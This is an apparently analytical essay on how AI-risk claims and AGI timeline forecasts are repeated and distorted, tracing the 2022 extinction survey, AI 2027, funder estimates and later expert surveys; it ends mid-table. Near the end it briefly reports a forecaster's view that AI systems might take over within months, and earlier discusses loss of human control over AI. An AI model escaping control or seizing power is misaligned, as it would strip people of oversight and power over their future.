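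Benson-Tilsen recommends the same habit. If people say "I think so mainly because Yudkowsky does", a listener can check whether Yudkowsky really thinks so and criticise his reasons, which is hard to do when the view is attributed to "everyone". The habit would also make outdated forecasts easier to correct. If someone says "2027, because that's Kokotajlo's median", a listener can correct them with a link to his later estimate, but if they say only "2027", the listener doesn't know whose forecast to check. The experiments by Alister and colleagues suggest that such wording also helps listeners discount a shared source.

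The forum member with the five-year median usually states probabilities close to their own impression, to avoid cascades of deference. They admit that they cannot fully separate that impression from other people's views, because it grew out of conversations with many people.

Another forum writer was reluctant to give any probabilities, because they contribute to information cascades and hide the useful reasoning behind them. Reasons are more informative than a number, but if forecasters stopped publishing numbers, others would have to guess their views from their grants and career moves, which are much easier to misread.

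Aaron Mai, another commenter on Clarke's post, proposed measuring how people defer as well as to whom. Participants would give a probability for a claim, see someone else's, and then give a new one. Mai suggested comparing the new answers with the result of combining the two opinions by multiplying their odds. If two people each say 60%, this gives 69%, which is right only if they reached their figures independently. If both took the 60% from Cotra, they should stay at 60%.

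## AI claims traced from their source to later uses

Forum members can say whom they trusted, but only a comparison of texts can show what happened to the wording of the claims they borrowed. Four claims about AI have a written record long enough to compare: a survey result about extinction, the scenario *AI 2027*, a funder's estimate from 2016, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Writers distorted the survey result the most, and some of the people who tried to correct them also made mistakes.

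### "Half of AI researchers"

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, sent a survey to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17%) responded. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports three questions about disaster, each sent to a different number of people.

The question that became famous was how likely it is that people will fail to control advanced AI and, as a result, die out or suffer "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It went to a random subset of respondents, and 162 people answered it. Their median answer was 10%, and 81 of them gave 10% or more.

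Another 149 people estimated the chance of the same outcome from a broader cause, "future AI advances", and their median was 5%. A larger group of 559 assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. Their median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was also 5%. In this group, 48% gave that outcome at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

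Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so the control question should have had the lower median, but it had the higher one. AI Impacts suggests that this could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that a specific story seemed more likely to people than the broader category containing it. Anyone looking for a single headline could choose between "half gave at least 5%" and "half gave at least 10%".

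Katja Grace, who led the survey, was among the first to shorten its wording. Her announcement referred to "x-risk from humans failing to control AI" and "human extinction from AI in general", and gave the full outcome, which included disempowerment, in footnotes (Grace, 2022). A reader complained that she had used two terms for the same thing. Anyone who copied her sentence without the footnotes would have left out disempowerment.

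The result reached a wide public in March 2023 through the New York Times. The columnist Ezra Klein quoted the control question in full and gave the median answer. Later that month the newspaper published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). The essay mentioned disempowerment in brackets, but attributed the answers to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies. Roughly 700 people took the survey, though fewer answered the control question, and AI Impacts had chosen them for their conference papers, not their employers. The essay also compared AI to a plane with a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard, which leaves out the possibility that people survive but lose power over their future.

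Harris and Raskin also gave a talk, *The AI Dilemma*. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quotes Harris as saying that 50% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". Harris signed an essay that kept the mention of disempowerment and gave a talk that left it out, so he must have known about it. A speaker has less time than an essayist, but Harris also wanted to alarm people. When he promoted the talk on Twitter, he wrote that half of the researchers thought there was a 10% chance "EVERYONE DIES".

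In April the physicist Max Tegmark, who describes himself as part of the AI safety research community, used the figure in a Time essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. Tegmark (2023) first wrote that "half of AI researchers" gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and later in the essay changed this to "half of all AI researchers". He linked to the survey both times. Futurism then repeated his first sentence.

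Several later writers kept more of the original. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, restored the mention of disempowerment but combined it with "nearly half", which matches the 48% from the question about long-run outcomes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticizes the next survey in the series, also mentioned disempowerment and gave the lower figure of 5%. A page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, quotes the long-run outcome exactly and calls the people surveyed respondents. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, however, calls them conference "attendees" and gives the 48% beside the figure of 738, although only 559 of them answered that question.

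| Text | Whose view | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control question, 2022 | Half of 162 respondents | At least 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Harari and colleagues, March 2023 | Half of "over 700" | At least 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Harris's talk, 2023 | Half of AI researchers | At least 10% | Extinction |
| BroBible's headline | Half of AI researchers | No figure | Extinction |
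| Tegmark, April 2023 | Half of all AI researchers | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Jacobin, January 2024 | Nearly half of those surveyed | At least 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Scientific American, on the 2023 survey | Half of respondents | At least 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* | 48% of respondents | At least 10% | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" |

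BroBible's headline that "half believe AI could cause humans to go extinct" omits a number. Taken literally, it understates the data, because three-quarters of the people who answered the long-run question gave an extremely bad outcome some chance. But many readers will take it to mean that half of researchers expect extinction.

The four texts that leave out disempowerment trace back to two people, because BroBible was quoting Harris and Futurism was quoting Tegmark. A reader who saw the figure in the New York Times, the talk, Time and Futurism that spring was seeing the same survey result four times.

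### How much the missing words matter

Replacing "respondents" with "researchers" matters only if the people who ignored the survey think differently from those who answered. Suppose that 83% of the people invited did not respond, and that half of the 17% who did gave at least 10%. The true share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given at least 10%, to about 92%, if all of them would have.

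AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025 mainly about the larger 2023 survey, says the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. In 2023, respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the median for all respondents. People who already worried about AI cannot have produced that figure by volunteering in large numbers. Dropping the word "respondents" in later uses probably changed the result only modestly.

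The disempowerment clause could matter much more. In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. Reporting the 46% as a risk of mass death would more than double his estimate of that risk. There is no such breakdown for the survey's respondents, some of whom wrote in their comments about outcomes other than extinction.

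Grace's reading of the answers has become more cautious. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, she guessed that many people who chose "extremely bad" were thinking of extinction-level disasters, because the median answers to the explicit questions were 5% and 10%. In the *FAQ*, she wrote that some evidence suggests literal extinction was only a small share of what respondents feared, and she conceded that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

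The percentage depends on how researchers ask for it. In a separate study that Grace discusses, college graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median probability of extinction was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower than the 5% that people gave as a percentage. Grace replies that someone who means a tiny chance but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5, and that researchers have observed the effect only once. Her reply is reasonable, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely much on the difference between 5% and 10%.

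### Corrections that also went wrong

In 2023, Mathias Sundin objected in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that only 162 of the 4,271 people invited had answered the control question, which he called a 4% response rate. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology coverage, made much the same point in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, writing that it was quite a stretch to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers.

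They were right about the wording, but the 4% is also misleading. AI Impacts showed the control question to a random subset of respondents so that it could ask more questions without lengthening the survey. In 2023, when it used the same system, 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it. The small group makes the result less precise but does not add a new source of bias. With 162 answers and a result of 50%, random variation gives a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%.

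The 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, settled part of the argument. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so "half" was at the top of the range. *Expert survey on AI risk* (2024), an explainer about these results, reports the range of medians, 5% to 10%, instead of only the highest.

Weiss-Blatt asked the New York Times and Time to publish corrections. Tegmark's essay on Time's website, last modified in August 2026, still contains both sentences. Two forum members raised the same problem. One pointed out that Tegmark's claim was true only of respondents, and the other wanted a correction to a post that had said "48% of researchers". Neither thought the survey was worthless, and the first offered to bet that a higher response rate would not change the result.

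### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027* describes its scenario on the opening page as a best guess about what superhuman AI might do to the world. It has two endings, one in which AI companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. The two endings cannot both come true, a clear sign to readers that the text was not a single prediction. But the phrase "best guess" and the year in the title suggested that it was.

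A scenario can be the most likely single story and still be unlikely. Suppose it has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening as described if the earlier ones have. The probability of the whole story is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A forecaster could reasonably consider it more likely than any other story of the same length and still expect it to be wrong somewhere.

The date in the title had a similar problem, which grew as Kokotajlo revised his forecast:

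| When | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| As the writing began | Median of 2027 |
| Publication, April 2025 | Median of 2028, most likely year 2027 |
| Early 2026 | Median for AGI at the end of 2030, most likely year 2028 for AI that matches top experts |

Single-year forecasts leave out most of Kokotajlo's uncertainty. In January 2026, his 10th percentile for artificial superintelligence was 2027 and his 90th percentile was 2195. Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Saying that the group expects superintelligence in 2027 misreports its forecast, because Kokotajlo gave only about a one-in-ten chance of it arriving by then.

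*AI 2027* reached politicians quickly. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it, which is good evidence of its reach but does not show that he believed the date. The newspapers that implied the group had been confident about 2027 are clearer examples of a forecast being repeated without its range of possible dates. Their mistake made the group's later forecasts look like a retreat from a claim it had never made.

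Kokotajlo and his coauthors share some responsibility for the misreadings, since they knowingly kept a year in the title of AI 2027 that was earlier than his median. Everyone who mentioned the scenario repeated the year, but only people who opened the supporting material saw the explanations of modes and medians. But the team also published its revisions and answered the misreadings by name. A reader who wanted to know what Kokotajlo thought in 2026 could find out in a few minutes, which most forecasters don't make possible.

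### Enough for a grant

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, which he then ran, would make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more with moderate robustness, and at 1% or more with high robustness.

A funder does not need to expect an event in order to prepare for it. Suppose a $1 million grant would do $50 million worth of good if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and none otherwise. It breaks even at a probability of 2%:

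1 million / 50 million = 0.02

The grant does $5 million worth of good on average if the probability is 10%, but only half its cost if the probability is 1%. Karnofsky's two figures would lead to opposite decisions about this grant, so anyone who repeats only the 10% hides how much depends on the less robust number. Someone who hears that Open Philanthropy funds AI safety "because transformative AI is coming within 20 years" would expect an event whose probability could be as low as 10%.

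Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors, a draft of which she posted on LessWrong in 2020, was meant to give such estimates a firmer basis. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using reference points, or anchors, from biology. The lowest is roughly the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the highest is the computation that evolution performed in producing brains. She then forecasts when somebody will be able and willing to pay for that much computation, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets. Weighting the anchors differently can move the forecast by decades.

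Cotra warned readers that many of the inputs were unsettled and that the numbers might still change. She asked them not to share the report in a "low-bandwidth" way, such as posting its main graphs on social media, because its conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She evidently foresaw that the charts might circulate without their caveats. People still cited her median of about 2050, which became one of the best-known numbers in the field.

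Karnofsky did not inflate his estimate when he returned to it in 2021. He gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. 2036 was 20 years after his original estimate, and the lower bound was still 10%. With Cotra's report to draw on, he added the two later dates, which made the range of possibilities clearer.

In 2022, Cotra raised her own figure for 2036 to about 35% and moved her median to about 2040. She announced the change as a revision and explained it at length, with reasons that others could dispute. The difference between 10% and 35% therefore doesn't show that repetition inflated the estimate or that anyone forgot a qualifier.

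Recent grant calls are harder to interpret as forecasts. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for about $40 million of technical AI safety research in 21 areas. A funder could justify such a programme whether it put the chance of transformative AI soon at 10% or 60%, so applicants can't tell from the call how likely the funder thinks it is.

The best evidence that people came to treat a probability as an expectation is still the forum commenter's recollection that people close to funders dismissed human intelligence enhancement because timelines were short. Nothing Karnofsky published in 2016 or 2021 supports that inference, since even his later figures left half the probability after 2060, but the funders may have had shorter timelines of their own by then. Settling this would require internal grant write-ups from several years, including rejections,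 along with each officer's probability at the time.

### An "if" in the title

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with techniques and an understanding of AI like today's. The title keeps the main condition, that someone builds it, but omits the conditions about techniques and understanding. A reader who knows only the title might therefore think that Yudkowsky and Soares consider superintelligence fatal however people build it.

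The recommendation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on the "if". Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence in the way the book describes. Without the condition, their warning becomes a prediction that everyone will die whatever governments do. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds it, and accepts that everyone would then almost certainly die. If nobody builds it, nobody dies from this cause, so the overall risk is about 50%, and dropping the "if" overstates it by about 50 points.

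The condition is unusually well protected because it is in the title, so anyone who names the book repeats it. Reviewers could still drop it when they described the argument in their own words. New Scientist headlined its review with the claim that AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what the book says, so it denied a version of the claim without the "if". The Guardian's headline was about how AI could kill us all. It also omits the condition, but its "could" is weaker than "everyone dies". Both headlines appeared beside the book's full title, so few readers can have missed the condition entirely.

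The book's website also corrects an overstatement of its own side's views. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher and Nobel laureate, had said in a video that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of disaster. According to a note on the site, that much confidence would be "insane".

The same page objects to the habit of asking people for their "p(doom)", a single probability of catastrophe from AI, because that number hides a condition. Two people could both say 60%. The first thinks disaster has a 60% chance whatever governments do. The second gives it 90% if they do nothing and 5% if they agree to stop, and thinks there is a 35% chance that they will agree:

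0.9 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.60

Both have the same p(doom), but only the second has a strong reason to campaign for an agreement. According to the page, if listeners assume that everyone with a high p(doom) is like the first, people may stop trying to prevent an avoidable disaster.

These numbers reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and was viewed more than 110 million times. His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave the number in its headline but not the decade. Like CBS News, Brown (2026) kept the word "could" in the title, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The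 article's summary gave the decade but not the number, and Brown attributed the view to people in the AI industry.

Axios reported a warning about superintelligence with its qualifications intact during one of the most heated weeks of debate on the subject. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and added that most people could die if that happened.

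Even if Hubinger's 10% had been quoted perfectly, readers could still have understood it in different ways. Axios points out that people inside an AI company may use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Readers who took the number as a warning may have understood it correctly, since Hubinger also wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Even as a very rough estimate, a 10% chance of that would be a good reason for alarm.

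The numbers in such lists also sometimes express different kinds of belief. Axios gives Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction as 10% to 20%, while *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him as thinking the existential threat is more than 50%, and presents this as his personal estimate. The higher number looks like an independent impression, and the lower one like an all-things-considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account. Someone who compares Hinton's higher number with other people's adjusted numbers is comparing answers to different questions, even if every quotation is accurate.

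### Whose misreadings count

Cases like these are easy to find because critics have already looked for mistakes. Suppose 200 articles mention the extinction survey and 20 of them leave out disempowerment. A critic could fill a long article with those 20, and its readers would have no way of knowing about the other 180. Harris and Tegmark appear in every critical account because they had large audiences and got something wrong, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how often other writers made mistakes.

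AI Impacts lists ten places that cited the 2022 survey, including the essay by Harari and colleagues, Klein's column, and articles in Bloomberg, Vox, Politico and The Economist. This list is a fairer starting point because nobody compiled it to show that people misquote surveys. Two coders could check all ten citations against the three questions, using the tracing method for medical claims, and count the changes in both directions. The list is short and favours prominent publications, but an error rate from it would be stronger evidence than any number of memorable examples.

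Even a high error rate in newspapers would not show what people in AI safety believe. BroBible's readers do not decide who gets grants, and an AI safety researcher who sees Tegmark's sentence in Time may already know the survey. Outsiders' misreadings could still influence the community indirectly, for example if newcomers bring them in or if members notice the public's alarm and mistake it for independent agreement. Checking whether members drop qualifiers when they talk to one another would be a more direct test.

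The cases are mixed on that question. Grace shortened her own survey's wording. Tegmark left out disempowerment although he had linked to the source, and forum readers caught the error in his sentence. Karnofsky kept his 10% figure for five years. *AI 2027* carried a misleading year, which its authors then spent months explaining.

A small case from November 2025 shows how a correction can work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had asked a panel of AI experts to estimate what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. The average estimate for the rapid-progress scenario was 23%, and the institute's report presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The two can be very different, because an expert could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and the rest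 a slower one, and so give rapid progress itself almost no chance.

EA Forum members noticed the mismatch and argued about it in the comments on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. According to an update there, the institute changed the report to give the result in the terms of the original question. The correction arrived within weeks because the full question was public, somebody compared it with the summary, and the institute was willing to change its text. Nobody had the same chance to check the remarks about short timelines that funders' acquaintances made in conversation.

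## Forecasts over time: shared evidence or mutual influence

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive go back far enough to compare with the record of AI progress. AI researchers in general shortened their timelines after major results and kept disagreeing with one another, which fits shared evidence better than copying. The earlier dates common in AI safety are harder to explain by shared evidence, because many well-informed outsiders have seen the same public results and still expect AGI about 20 years later than people in AI safety do.

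### What each explanation predicts

If forecasters are responding to shared evidence, forecasts from separate groups should move together after new AI results. If they are influencing each other, forecasts should also move after prominent essays or talks that contain no new results, disagreement should shrink even when little new evidence appears, and community members should forecast different dates from equally informed outsiders.

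Influence should also mainly affect forecasts on questions that people discuss. Someone can pick up a date for AGI from a friend, but few people have friends who have predicted when robots will fold laundry.

### Surveys from 2012 to 2026

The main surveys asked when AI would have an even chance of reaching a defined level:

| When | Who answered | What AI would have to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
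| 2012–13 | 170 people in four expert groups | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers | Every or almost every task | 2060 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 machine-learning researchers | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
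| Around the start of 2025 | 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals | Same as 2016 | 2030 |
| April–May 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Nearly all non-physical work, better than most professionals | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The first row comes from Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Both the definition and the people surveyed had changed by 2016, so the later date that year does not show that experts had become more sceptical. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, while only 29 were among the most cited AI authors. People who work on AGI may be inclined to expect it early, and according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the AGI groups did give the earliest dates. Insiders were already giving earlier dates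 than other experts more than a decade ago, so recent repetition cannot be the only reason for the gap.

For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers contacted 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, and 21% responded. Some of the same people answered again in the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could be due to chance. Their forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier, so researchers can notice faster progress without moving their long-range dates earlier too.

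These combined dates may not match any date that a respondent gave. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents to the AI Impacts surveys each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

Survey dates can also be repeated without their qualifiers. The question behind the 2047 date included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the date without this condition. It also describes the milestone as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human, which is Müller and Bostrom's much weaker definition. The review warns that wording can change survey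 answers by decades.

### The sharp drop in 2023

The researchers' forecast date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 16 months. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that during those months ChatGPT came out and two open letters warning about AI were widely publicised. New evidence and prominent opinions arrived together, so the timing fits both shared evidence and mutual influence.

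Respondents still gave a wide range of dates in 2023. The researchers could estimate the average more precisely than in 2022, but they attribute this to the larger sample and say that predictions had not converged.

Respondents also gave very different dates when the question changed slightly. Those who named a year for each probability put an even chance 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The date was 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation. Someone repeating a date they had heard would probably give much the same answer to each version. These researchers seem to have worked out an answer on the spot, which makes copying a poor explanation for most of their forecasts.

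Forecasts for individual tasks slightly favor mutual influence. The dates for 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. That is roughly what we would expect from mutual influence, since people talk about AGI far more than about individual tasks such as laundry. But respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move. The date for automating every occupation, which few people discuss in those terms, also moved 48 years earlier. The expected wait fell by about a third for both general forecasts, from 37 years to 24 for all tasks and from 142 to 93 for all occupations.

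Researchers' experience of their own fields does not explain the shift. In 2022, 56% said progress had sped up during their time in the field, compared with 60% in 2023 and an even higher share in 2016. They were probably reacting to results outside their own fields, such as ChatGPT, or to other people's interpretations of those results.

The next round, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. Its organisers summarised their findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

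### Forecasters who can see the crowd

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and earn a score for accuracy. According to The Decoder, its users in July 2023 expected a weak form of AGI by January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had expected in early 2020. Most of that change came before ChatGPT's release, since the forecast date was already 2028 by the end of October 2022. Over roughly the same period, researchers' forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys hardly changed.

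Metaculus users may have noticed the importance of language models before most researchers did. They may also have influenced one another, because they can see the site's combined forecast before they enter their own. Different definitions could also explain some of the difference, since the weak AGI question sets a lower bar than "every task". The researchers' later move in the same direction is some evidence for the first explanation, because people who had merely copied one another would have had no special reason to move before the researchers did.

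By December 2024, the site's forecast for a stronger kind of AGI that includes robotic abilities gave a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2031. Users were answering a harder question than in the 2023 forecast, so the difference between the two forecasts doesn't show that they had become more cautious.

An experiment on the site could measure influence directly by hiding the combined forecast from a random half of users until they answer. No one appears to have published such a test for AGI dates.

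### Following the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity.

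| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same experts and superforecasters answered both times, so new participants cannot explain the change in their averages. All three groups moved in the same direction during nine months of rapid progress, as expected if they were responding to shared evidence. The public, who probably follow AI least closely, moved least. The gap between superforecasters and experts also halved. Deference to experts could have caused this, but deference alone would not explain why the superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts on two other questions. They expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, against the experts' 2030, and their date for AGI was 2047, against 2050.

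Those AGI dates are also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and 2050 was the median date if that happens. Treating the two medians as one person's view gives:

P(most panellists agree by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

On this view, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, because the experts put the 75% point of their conditional forecast at 2065. The institute states the condition in its text but omits it from the heading, where it says only that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

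Wording may also affect the panel's other results. A commenter on a post by the EA Forum user titotal argued that the baseline in the institute's question about scenarios for 2030 assumed faster progress than several other forecasts. Panellists who expected slower progress may have had no suitable option.

### Insiders and outsiders

The clearest comparison uses the AI Impacts definition, AI that outperforms people at every task. In October 2023, researchers expected this by 2047. About 15 months later, half of the 421 people who took a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website about AI progress, expected it by 2030. According to Epoch AI, most of these respondents were junior AI professionals, and their views were fairly common in the AI safety community. The months between the surveys or the way AI Impacts combined its answers could explain some of the 17-year gap, but probably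 not most of it.

Even this comparison depends on which summary of the AI Digest survey people read. Epoch AI says the survey's definition covered every task, seemingly including robotics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same 2030 median as a forecast for AI that is better at every cognitive task, which is a less demanding standard.

Selection could explain much of the gap. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, which would attract people who already took AI seriously. A survey at Harvard University, taken before a public event on AI risk began, shows how strong such selection can be. The typical audience member put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), while the median AI researcher had given 5% to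 a similar question in 2023.

Staff at AI companies may also know things that outsiders do not. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff at Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Colleagues who talk every day could influence one another, but the staff also have a different experience of AI from the public. 59% of them said that AI cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the American adults who use AI at work.

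The staff and the public reason alike about some consequences of AI. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The groups seem to differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become.

The institute's expert panel is a better comparison for AI safety, since it includes leading computer scientists and people from AI companies. In spring 2026, these experts gave 2050 as their conditional date for AGI, while the AI Futures Project expected AI to replace a leading company's programmers by 2028. The milestones differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of about 20 years. Public results therefore only partly explain the AI safety community's timelines. Its members must also interpret those results differently, whether because of their own models of AI progress, because the field attracted people who already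 held such views, or because members influenced one another.

### What moved the forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons when it revises a forecast, so others can check them against events. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than give up AI for coding. The update cited newly tested models and a shorter doubling time for the length of software task AI can complete. Kokotajlo also lowered his own requirement for an automated coder after one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him.

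In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier, although they had added evidence about programmers' productivity and company revenue. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to a later date during 2025 and to an earlier one in April, then changed it very little in August, whereas naive herders would have kept moving theirs in the same direction.

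A much larger change came in November. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. The conversion works if acceleration is measured in doublings:

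2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All six co-authors now expected that in 2027 a leading company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously expected the earliest date of the six, with an even chance of this happening before 2029.

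They named METR's report as the biggest single reason, so they were responding to evidence, but also to one organisation's judgement. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's part between about 1.2 and 2.4. If METR had misjudged the figure, all six forecasts would have shifted because of the same mistake.

The post is also more conditional than its title, which says that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". According to the text, AI of this kind will "likely" arrive in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down by much.

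Eight days later, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other responses to METR's report. Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many sceptics remained. Mowshowitz makes clear that the AI Futures Project, Christiano and Patel were all reacting to the same report, so their forecasts are not three independent confirmations.

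Two other reports that autumn gave evidence of rapid progress. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so some of the increase could come from choosing tasks that suit them better. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) used OpenAI's data on how badly its base models predict unseen text. METR found that this error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

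Both publications appeared after the AI Futures Project revised its dates, so neither caused the change. They strengthen the case for shared evidence because they concern a different company. However, they are less independent than they look, because OpenAI supplied the data for both and METR also wrote the report on Anthropic.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, raise a similar problem. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". A month later, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported Legg's provisional estimate. Both can see the company's unreleased systems, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. They also seem to define AGI differently, since Hassabis means AI with the full range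 of human cognitive abilities, while Legg's term suggests a lower bar. Both benefit if investors believe that AGI is near. Still, either may have better evidence than any outsider, and a careful listener could reasonably give their view a good deal of weight while counting it only once.

### How past forecasts turned out

If repetition had made the AI safety community too confident about rapid progress, its members should have overestimated what AI would do next. The AI Digest survey tested this by asking for forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results:

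| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
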